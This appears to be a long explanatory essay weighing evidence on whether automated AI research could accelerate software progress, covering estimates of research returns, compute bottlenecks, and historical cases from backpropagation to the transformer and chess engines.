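All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. An estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution, because it includes progress that the extra compute made possible. Suppose r appears to be 1.4, but half of the improvement came from growing compute. Then r for labour alone is 0.7, and a loop that seemed to accelerate would slow down.

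Eth and Davidson raise this objection and give several replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and researchers may be able to learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, remove bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also turn to work that needs little compute, such as building better tools around a finished model.

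These replies show how labour might make up for fixed compute, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from labour. Eth and Davidson concede that the workarounds could slow progress. They add that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries, because nobody had designed algorithms for it before, and that this supply would stop if hardware were fixed. They therefore lower their estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which leaves acceleration uncertain.

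In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put numbers on each adjustment.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Double it, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Remove growth in the compute for experiments | 3 |
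| Remove discoveries that need a new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easier discoveries running out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

They make the first cut for compute fairly small because they think near-frontier experiments matter most. Compute has grown, but so have the largest training runs, so researchers can't run more near-frontier experiments than before. For the second cut, they compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, but held the level of performance fixed, which left out gains that appear only at larger scales. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

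The result depends heavily on the doubling in the second row. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Without that factor, the calculation would give about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the start.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one reason to raise estimates of r and one to lower them. It puts recent software progress at about 10-fold a year, while earlier estimates of r for language models assumed threefold. If research effort grew as fast as those estimates assumed, the faster progress alone would about double r. But much of the measured progress may come from a few advances, such as the transformer, whose benefits grow with scale. Efficiency would then keep improving as training runs grew, even if nobody discovered anything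 new, and estimates of r would attribute those gains to current research. The article concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but still possible.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden use their value of r to simulate what happens after full automation, with compute held constant. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress means the combined progress from software and hardware in a year at recent rates. They assume that software contributes half of it, so three years of progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

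The simulation starts from an estimate of how much software progress speeds up before the feedback begins. Davidson and Houlden consider the same 900-fold increase in labour as in Forethought's interviews. The interviewees' direct guesses average a 5-fold speedup for AI progress as a whole, or 10-fold for software alone. Their answers about each separate source of improvement implied 28-fold. A simple formula gives 15-fold, assuming that progress grows with the square root of labour and that extra copies partly duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower range, from 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

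This initial speedup accounts for much of the 60% forecast. A steady speedup of 6 would be enough to fit three years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden give equal weight to each doubling between 2 and 32, so the chance of an initial speedup above 6 is about 60%. In the full simulation, feedback speeds up some runs and slows others. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months takes an average speedup of 18. The chance of an initial speedup above 18 is only about 20%, but the simulation gives about a 40% chance of that much progress in four months.

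The forecast also assumes that software can still improve a great deal. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, which would allow 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They describe the model as a rough calculation and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers.

Changes to the model have moved the results only moderately. When Davidson and Houlden added the time needed to train each new system, the probabilities barely changed. When they let automation arrive gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 32%, probably because that version starts with a higher r and more distant limits. Using a different model, the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that counting training time somewhat slowed the transition to much more capable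 AI and made very fast transitions less likely. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say the limited data suggest it could not happen through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

None of these forecasts uses an estimate of how many years earlier an advance could have been made. Greenblatt and Lifland's factors of 10 and 20 come closest, since they rest on the same judgment in reverse. Davidson and Houlden include a similar thought experiment among their reasons for expecting a large initial speedup. They imagine a laboratory with 30 times fewer researchers who each think 30 times more slowly, and write that this suggests a big multiplier, but they give no number. Chan and colleagues also say that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower,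 but they use r to calculate a tenfold acceleration.

The estimates of r share only one premise with the argument from earlier invention, which is that more research labour would have produced more progress. They compare growth rates, so they would be the same whether each advance came as soon as it was feasible or ten years later. Evidence that the transformer could have been invented in 2012 would not change r directly, but it would affect how much of the measured progress to credit to researchers and how much to hardware. Eth and Davidson suggest investigating whether rapid growth in hardware made the transformer possible, but leave the question open.

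## The case that compute sets the pace

Sceptics of a large speedup tend to think that growing hardware made advances like the transformer possible. In their view, computing power determined which ideas researchers could test, which ones worked and which ones people noticed, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of discoveries to make.

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argued for this view in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. As historical evidence, Besiroglu said that software has improved about as fast as hardware, that the main advances have come from laboratories with many chips, and that many of those advances were ways to use hardware better.

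### Matching rates of progress

Besiroglu estimates that traditional software has become about 30% more efficient each year, which he says roughly matches Moore's law, the long-run trend towards denser and cheaper chips. AI software improved at a similar rate until the deep learning era, when it began to improve faster. At about the same time, developers began to increase their training compute faster. He takes the timing as a hint that the extra compute was very important to the speedup.

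Others had noticed the resemblance earlier. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. That year, Robin Hanson discussed possible explanations in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. For example, hardware and algorithms might both improve fast because both are digital, or because their designers use the same improving software. The explanation that best fitted what he had heard was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but cannot explore most of them on the computers they have. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that pay off only on larger machines.

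If either of these last two explanations is right, advances in hardware drive advances in algorithms. Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains. He also predicted that algorithms that work in parallel would keep improving, while those that work one step at a time would improve more slowly because chips were no longer getting much faster at single steps. The transformer, a parallel design that appeared four years later, fits that prediction.

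Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* tentatively makes a similar argument. It makes sense for progress in algorithms to depend on progress in chips if people find algorithms by running many experiments, or if the algorithms work well only at large scale. There would be no such dependence if new algorithms came purely from theoretical insight.

The match between hardware and algorithmic progress is only rough. One of Hanson's examples is the simulation of many bodies that attract one another by gravity. Over 30 years, hardware made it 10 million times faster and algorithms made it 10 billion times faster. The annual gains look similar, at about 1.7-fold for hardware and 2.2-fold for algorithms, but the total gain from algorithms was a thousand times larger. For many other problems, the match fails. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021),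 about half of all families of algorithms improved little or not at all, while 14% improved enough to transform how people could use them. On moderate-sized problems, 30% to 43% of the families improved at least as much as hardware did. Some of the families that did not improve may already have been close to the best possible. But all the families had the same improving computers, so faster hardware alone cannot explain why some improved so much more than others.

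Something else might also have driven both trends, such as economic growth or the speed at which researchers learn from one another. But a cause that general should have sped up many other technologies too, and hardly any have improved as fast as computers.

### Laboratories with many chips

Besiroglu also observes that new algorithms and network designs tend to come from companies with many chips rather than from universities or small institutes. But those companies also employ many of the best-paid researchers, so this pattern does not show whether the chips or the researchers mattered more.

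His examples of advances that were about hardware include the transformer, which made use of parallel chips; FlashAttention, which arranges the attention calculation to run more efficiently on a graphics chip; and the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. These show that compute was valuable enough for people to work hard at using it well. But FlashAttention came mainly from researchers at Stanford University. Both it and the Chinchilla rule also let people get more from the chips they already had, which is what automated researchers with fixed hardware would be trying to do.

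Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another reason so many advances suit large machines. Researchers may have looked for such advances because their machines kept growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small training runs, although some academic laboratories do. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers might look for these algorithms and find kinds of advances that have been rare so far.

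Patel objected that compute and AI progress could rise together without one causing the other. He pointed out that companies with less compute have beaten companies with more. When OpenAI was starting out, its founders worried in emails about how much more compute Google DeepMind had, but OpenAI later overtook it. He thought Anthropic had since done something similar to OpenAI.

Erdil replied that we should expect such cases if research needs both compute and good thinking. A company with a dysfunctional culture can waste its chips and lose to a smaller company with a better team. But excellent leadership cannot make up for having far too few chips, just as a brilliant general will not get far with an army of 100. So Patel's examples are compatible with a compute limit. But by the same reasoning, the success of companies with many chips does not show that compute was the scarcer input. We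 also can't infer much from a company with a few times less compute than its rival about what would happen if a workforce grew several hundredfold while its chips stayed the same.

Patel then cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They expected to make about a third as much as usual. Kokotajlo chose a thirtieth because he was imagining automated researchers that think 30 times as fast as people. With the same chips, they would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. If they made a third as much progress per hour of thinking, they would still progress 10 times as fast as people do.

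Besiroglu distrusts such answers because researchers often credit an elegant idea to impress paper reviewers. Erdil objects that one researcher who loses most of their chips can still use what everyone else discovers with theirs. If the whole industry had 30 times less compute, there would be fewer discoveries to borrow, and nobody has tested such a cut. The tenfold figure could therefore be much too high for the field as a whole.

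Erdil has debated how soon AI will transform the economy with Matthew Barnett, a former colleague at Epoch AI who expects it in about a third of the time Erdil does. Even so, they agreed that limited ability to run experiments holds back a lot of software progress. Erdil expects more compute to lead to new algorithms because it will let people try more things.

### New algorithms on old hardware

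One way to divide credit between hardware and software is to run a new program on an old computer. If a modern chess program plays well on an old machine, much of the improvement must have come from the program. In estimates of this kind, hardware often accounts for about half the progress in chess and Go.

Gwern argues that people misread these results. As with the recipe sent back to 2008, running the finished method on old machines does not show whether anyone would have found it using those machines. Measuring only how much faster new computers run the finished program leaves out how much they helped researchers find it. Gwern therefore treats the 50% as a loose lower bound on hardware's contribution, and thinks most of the clever algorithms would never have appeared if the computation a dollar buys had stopped increasing.

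He gives three reasons. When compute is scarce, researchers spend their time on hand-made adjustments that have no lasting value. They also lack the compute for the trial and error that published papers leave out. And if someone proposes the right idea, they can test it only on a small scale, so the results are unconvincing and hardly anyone reads the paper.

Gwern argues that the usual reading, which gives hardware only half the credit for progress, has absurd implications. On that reading, if computers had stopped improving in about 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, progress would have continued at half speed. By about 2023, researchers using those cards would have built AlphaGo Master, a Go program that beat the best professionals in 2017, and GPT-4 would have followed a decade or so later.

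The example is persuasive partly because nobody could train GPT-4 on a modest number of 2011 graphics cards, even with the full recipe. Training it takes enormous compute, but we can't infer from this how many of the ideas behind it people could have found on small machines.

Gwern's reasons would also apply differently to automated researchers. Millions of them could read every neglected paper and repeat the promising experiments, and a company could tell them not to waste time on adjustments that won't last. The shortage of trial and error is harder to overcome, because every trial uses compute. The shortage may be worst for the most valuable ideas, since Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and check.

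### The price of a modern training run

MIT FutureTech based its price estimates for Claude Opus on a training run of about 10²⁶ operations, which it multiplied by the estimated cost of one operation at each of the three dates. ENIAC was the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, and Titan was the largest supercomputer of 2012. The row for machine-years is calculated from the speeds.

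| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Nvidia H100 chip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 500 | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| What the cost includes | construction and 9 years of power | construction, an upgrade and 7 years of power | rent of $1.50 an hour |
| Machine-years needed | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 470 | 8,000 |
| Total cost in 2026 dollars | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

The speeds assume that Titan reached 25% of its theoretical maximum and that an H100 reaches 40%. The calculation also assumes, generously, that ENIAC would run at full speed for nine years without a break. These assumptions don't affect the conclusion for 1946, when the run would have cost about 70 million times the world's present annual output.

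MIT FutureTech gives examples to support its claim that algorithms and data follow compute. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks with many layers, before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr reviewed 30 years of work on neural networks and wrote that slow computers kept the networks small.

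Large collections of text also depended on hardware. When IBM built Candide, a statistical translation system, in 1988, it used the digitised record of the Canadian parliament, which was barely large enough. The text that people train models on today exists because billions of people could afford computers and internet connections. Even turning old books into digital text takes good text-recognition software, which is a product of AI.

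This account is convincing for the early decades, but by 2012 a government or a very large company could have afforded the run, at an estimated $12 billion. It would still have been a huge project, because finishing within a year would have taken about 470 copies of the world's largest supercomputer, at $97 million each, and nearly 4 gigawatts of electricity. The $12 billion estimate is lower than the purchase price of those machines because it includes only the share of their seven-year life that the run would have used.

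More importantly, researchers did not need to train Claude Opus to discover the ideas behind it. Training GPT-2 took about 10²¹ operations, 100,000 times fewer than Claude Opus. At the 2012 price per operation, that run would have cost about $120,000. If the price had fallen steadily since 1946, the same run would have cost about $2 million in 2005 and $1 billion in 1990. A search that took a thousand such runs would have cost $120 million in 2012. So the cost of compute alone can explain why nobody built something like GPT-2 in 1990. But by 2012 a large company could have afforded both the model and a long search for it, if it had been able to collect the text.

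A sceptic can reply that the people exploring neural networks did not have such budgets. AlexNet came from a professor and two graduate students, and Gwern thinks deep learning took off when graphics chips became cheap enough for graduate students. But in that case the chips and the money existed, and nobody with the money thought the idea worth pursuing, so in that sense progress was limited by ideas. Automated researchers at a leading AI company would be in a better position, since the company already spends heavily on experiments.

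The prices also complicate Besiroglu's point about timing. They imply that the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 and has grown about 1.4-fold a year since, so hardware did not improve faster once deep learning began. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The remaining growth, about threefold a year, must have come mainly from higher spending. Companies spent more partly because the results impressed them, so influence ran from good ideas to compute as well as from compute to good ideas.

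### How much acceleration this view allows

In its strictest form, the sceptics' view implies that better algorithms are useless without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this extreme with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T is 100 and A is 25, in arbitrary units, so capability is 2,500. Automated researchers can raise A to 100, which quadruples capability. After that, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. This produces a one-time burst of progress, as in the independent-lag model.

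The real world is less extreme, but MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to scale-dependent advances. Slower growth in compute could therefore matter a great deal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies a model of this kind to OpenAI's own projection of its compute. It forecasts that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the recent trend continued. The forecast assumes no software intelligence explosion, so it isn't evidence against one.

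Besiroglu and Erdil hold a milder view. Erdil expects automated researchers to improve software, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, until a lack of compute stops them, and he says people have poor intuitions about where that point is. This leaves room for a temporary severalfold speedup, or even Kokotajlo's tenfold one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* caps the speedup at about 30 times under one common formula, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that it is not obvious that labour and compute limit each other in this way.

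A temporary tenfold speedup could still change a great deal, but a software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether current AI systems help research enough to sustain that acceleration. They count experimental compute as part of research effort so that they don't credit researchers with gains from more chips. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

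Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained about 16 points, and a 9% increase per point compounds to about a factor of four over 16 points. They think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

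The margin depends on how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If AI had only doubled the staff's productivity, the actual figure would be about 4%, below both thresholds.

Besiroglu's doubts depend on when automation arrives. Patel asked him how likely a software intelligence explosion would be if AI matched human abilities in general by 2027. He answered "quite high", because compute would not have grown very much by then, so better software must have produced a lot of the progress.

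## Why past breakthroughs came when they did

More researchers would have shortened some past delays but not others. A missing idea could hold up a breakthrough, but so could slow chips, missing data, poor programming tools, or funders' lack of belief in the work. Researchers directly produce ideas and tools, and can produce some kinds of data, but they can't produce faster chips.

The table applies these categories to five famous advances. The feasibility dates are rough and assume a sponsor who would pay for a large project.

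| Advance | Feasible | Discovered | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | late 1970s, for reading handwritten digits | 1963, and again later | hardware, then also tools and belief |
| AlexNet | about 2009 | 2012 | labelled photographs, cheap parallel chips, tools |
| Transformer | between 2005 and 2012 | 2017 | a series of ideas |
| Chinchilla | 2020 | 2022 | very large training runs, and a strong reason to check |
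| Reasoning models | 2022 or 2023 | 2024 | a capable enough model to start from, then unclear |

People who estimate such dates already know which ideas worked, so they probably underestimate how hard the ideas were to find.

### Backpropagation and AlexNet

Backpropagation traces a network's error back from the output, layer by layer, to work out how training should adjust each parameter. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, dates from 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues combined it with backpropagation in 1989. Most AI researchers still took decades to accept that networks with many layers were promising.

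Hooker mainly blames the hardware. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which a parallel machine can split into many small operations and do at the same time. Standard processors of the time carried out instructions one after another and fetched data through a single channel. Some researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel machines. But most specialised machines of that period suited logic programs, and chips designed for neural networks had no consumer market to fund improved versions. Video games provided that market for graphics chips, and in the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

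The programming tools were poor too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited logic. Most people working on neural networks programmed in lower-level languages, and dedicated packages such as Torch appeared only in the early 2000s. With more researchers, the field could have written such packages sooner.

A richer sponsor could also have paid for a useful neural network sooner. LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten digits, used about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per image. If a training step takes three times as much arithmetic as reading an image, the network's 168,000 training steps took about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. A workstation finished them in three days, while ENIAC would have needed four years. If the computation a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, as it did on average from 1946 to 2012, a sponsor with 100 times the budget could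 have paid for the same training in 1978, about 11 years before anyone did.

In 1963, though, the idea was too early to be useful. Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there was hardly anything to train with it. He says much the same about convolutional networks in the 1970s. Residual connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers, appeared in the 1980s without any effect, and other researchers reinvented them in 2015. The field was not short of these ideas, since researchers kept reinventing them, and a larger workforce might only have reinvented backpropagation more often.

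In a 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, Naomi Freundlich attributed the 1980s revival of neural networks to better learning methods as well as to cheap memory and more computing power.

AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. Andrej Karpathy thinks Yann LeCun would have recognised both the design and the training method in 1989. The hardware, software and data had changed since then. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs AlexNet was trained on, appeared in 2009, and its makers paid online workers to clean up the labels. Karpathy therefore gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger, built the image search engine and wrote the software for programming graphics chips. He describes the work of the three people behind AlexNet as the "final assembly".

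Karpathy then asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. He could think of no single thing, only general support for the large organisations that improve everyone's hardware and software. But a very large workforce could do many things at once, and much of what he listed was work that people did, such as writing software and checking labels. Raw computing power was less of an obstacle than it seems. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time. In 2005, the supercomputer BlueGene/L could have performed that many in under two hours.

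A rich sponsor who knew in 2005 how to train a neural network to recognise images would have lacked labelled photographs and software more than chips. Without that knowledge, the sponsor would have had to pay for a million labelled photographs to test a method that most experts considered a dead end. Extra labour could perhaps have saved several years, but only if it had gone into neural networks.

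### The transformer

The transformer is the best example of an advance that waited for ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computation for every model that Vaswani and colleagues trained for their paper, including the ones they trained to see what happened when they removed a component. The total was about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, had a theoretical maximum of 27 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 25% of that speed,

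4 × 10¹⁹ / (0.25 × 27 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5,900 seconds,

or about 1.6 hours. A single graphics card of the kind that trained AlexNet, with a maximum of about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second, would have needed about three years at the same efficiency. A laboratory with 100 such cards would have needed 12 days.

This calculation counts only arithmetic. The graphics cards that trained AlexNet had 3 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 16 on the chips that trained the transformer, so researchers in 2012 might have had to split the larger models between cards. Training one network on thousands of Titan's chips would also have required software that did not exist. Data was a smaller problem, because much of the translated text used to train the transformer, such as European Parliament debates, was already available.

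The biggest omission is failed attempts. Barnett counts only published experiments, so he calls his totals a lower bound on the computation that researchers used. A more careful team might have managed with less, so the totals are not a lower bound on what researchers needed. He also leaves out the earlier research that a paper builds on, and later tests at larger scale. If the unpublished work took 100 times as much computation as the published experiments, the search would have taken about a week on Titan and three years at the laboratory with 100 cards. A government or a large company could therefore have run the search in 2012, but a typical university group would have struggled to.

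The same arithmetic gives an earliest plausible date. In 2005, BlueGene/L could have run the published experiments in two days to a week, depending on its efficiency, but a search 100 times as large would have taken six months to two years. Its owners are very unlikely to have given it up for that long.

A researcher in 2012 would also have lacked several of the transformer's parts. Attention came into use for translation in 2014, and residual connections became popular in 2015. Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces, was adopted for translation in 2016. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments behind it took 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which Titan could have done in about 22 minutes. The transformer came five years later than the hardware of 2012 would have allowed, but only about one year after the last of these parts, so it looks like one step in a chain of advances.

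The ideas may not have been reachable by thought alone, either. In Gwern's imagined route to the transformer, deeper networks stop training properly until someone adds residual connections. He suspects that inventors would then have to try a cruder form of attention, which looks at only one or a few words, before they thought of letting every word contribute. He leaves the choice of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a reasonable range, to trial and error. Even with hindsight, his route depends on experiments at several points. More researchers would probably have shortened the five years, but they would still have had to wait for results between steps.

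### Chinchilla and reasoning models

In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. It corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier, which had led companies to build models that were too big for the amount of text they learned from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, suggests two reasons for the delay. The error did little harm until training runs became enormous, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it was also expensive, because it required comparing a series of very large runs.

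Both reasons limit what extra labour could have achieved. If the first is right, correcting the rule earlier would have helped little at the time. If the second is right, a shortage of compute caused part of the delay. Still, the 2020 rule was public, and a company with more researchers might have assigned someone to check it sooner.

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it attempts each problem 64 times with a 5% chance of success per attempt, it solves 96% of problems at least once. If the chance is 0.01%, it solves fewer than 1% of them and has almost nothing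 to learn from.

The method therefore needed a fairly capable language model to start from, and building one took a great deal of compute. GPT-4 was probably good enough in early 2023, and some earlier models may have been, which suggests that the method came a year or two after a suitable model existed. Compute may not explain that lag, since Barnett notes that this kind of training has generally used much less compute than the initial training on text. But leading companies don't publish their failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody had the idea, several teams tried it and failed, or the people who could have tried it were busy with something else.

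### Failed prototypes and unpopular ideas

Gwern's point about trial and error leads to a circular problem. Researchers who knew the right techniques could have built impressive neural networks on existing supercomputers years before AlexNet, and those prototypes would have justified more investment. But finding the techniques required building many prototypes that failed, and nobody would lend a supercomputer for that. The search had to wait until researchers could afford many failed attempts.

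Competition from programs that contain a lot of expert knowledge made this worse, because on a small computer with little data they usually beat general methods that have to learn everything. So the methods that would eventually improve most with scale gained a reputation for failure, and forecasts that they would work on the computers of 2010 or 2030 sounded like wishful thinking. Gwern concludes that neural networks could not have succeeded in the 1970s. He thinks the field had plenty of ideas but no results to show which were good.

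The argument is convincing for the 1970s, but it weakens as computers improve. By 2012, Titan could have run a thousand failed attempts, each as large as all the published transformer experiments together, in only about ten weeks. The obstacle by then was that nobody would have used Titan for this for so long. A company of automated researchers would not need to be persuaded that neural networks work, though it might neglect some other approach that looks as hopeless today as neural networks once did.

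GPT-3 shows that an idea can go untried for years because nobody is willing to pay to test it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern puts the cost of training it in 2020 at about $5 million, which was a lot for a machine learning project but very little for a government or a large industrial company. In 2017, a company had already used about half as much computation to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. Gwern says the idea of simply making networks much larger was unpopular and hard to prove in advance.

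Ordinary caution explains part of the three-year gap between the transformer in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. The transformer was new, and the first two GPT models gave OpenAI reasons to build the third. But a lack of chips or clever ideas was not the main obstacle, and more researchers would have helped only if some of them had both believed that larger models would work better and controlled a budget.

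### Running new methods on old machines

Hooker points out that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers can partly test this by running new methods within the limits of an old machine, but that doesn't show how long people would have taken to find those methods.

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 neural network for reading digits. The original images are probably lost, so he took digits from a later collection and shrank them to the same size. The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original. He then added methods developed after 1989, one after another, without making the network larger.

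| Version | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.1% |
| With a modern way of scoring errors | 4.4% |
| With a modern rule for adjusting parameters | 3.6% |
| With slightly shifted copies of the images | 2.2% |
| With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a simpler response function for its neurons | 1.6% |
| With seven times as many images | 1.25% |

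Without the extra images, the later methods removed about 60% of the errors. In 1989, they would have lengthened training from three days to almost 12. A laboratory with ten workstations could have tested 100 possible changes, at 12 days each, in four months. There was therefore enough compute for this search, and the improvements were a real backlog of ideas that no one had thought of yet.

Karpathy then tried several more methods but gained little. A tiny transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network, and many other inventions from the 33 years after 1989 help only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer. On this evidence, a huge workforce in 1989 could have more than halved the errors of a digit reader, but it could not have built anything like modern AI on the same machines.

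An estimate from chess implies a larger backlog. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, Hippke played Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slower versions of itself and older programs. Hippke estimated that Stockfish could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

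Hippke revised this estimate in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* in July 2021. He repeatedly halved the program's thinking time and measured how many rating points it lost. The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points, but the twelfth lowered it by 335. He then matched each level to old computers, using measurements of how fast they ran Stockfish. This moved the estimated date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The chess programs of the time did not reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006, so better software would have reached it nine or ten years earlier.

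In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke acknowledged giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no desktop computer had in 1994. This favored the old machines in the tests, but nobody had adapted the program to old processors. Adapting it might have made it a few times faster.

Developers also used modern computers to find Stockfish's improvements, testing each change by having the program play thousands of quick games, some lasting only 30 seconds. By Hippke's figures, a fast processor of 2021 runs Stockfish about 560 times as fast as a typical one of 1999. A thousand 30-second games, played one after another, take about eight hours on the newer machine and would take more than six months on the older one. Programmers in the 1990s could have run the finished program, but they could not have tested their ideas this way without using far more computers or having the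 program search much less deeply.

In early 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the language model GPT-2. Seven years later, training a model with Karpathy's program nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less, and the model matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at the causes: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips more efficiently, and 8-fold from better training text. If the guess is right, OpenAI could have trained an equally good model in 2019 for about $430 with the later methods and training text.

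The largest factor comes from better text. Choosing good text takes labour, but people selected nanochat's educational web pages with the help of a language model far stronger than GPT-2, and nobody had such a model in 2019. The better data therefore partly reflects hardware progress since then.

### Models that have read only old text

A more direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2017, prompt it for a thousand new network designs, and use a modern model to check whether any of them resembles the transformer. This is the closest practical equivalent to sending researchers who have never heard of the transformer back in time. The model being tested could itself be a transformer, because its training text would not describe that design.

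Nobody appears to have published this test, although its parts exist separately. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents one model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on scientific papers, patents and web text available by the end of that year. But these models learn by filling in hidden words and are used to classify and compare texts, so they can't write research proposals. In *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), AI agents proposed new network designs, and an automated system checked the code, trained the networks and scored them on 29 benchmarks. But the agents could consult a library of 297 papers on language models and search the current literature, so they already knew about the transformer.

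Physics has had tests closer to the proposed one. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that later led to quantum theory, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without connecting the observations.

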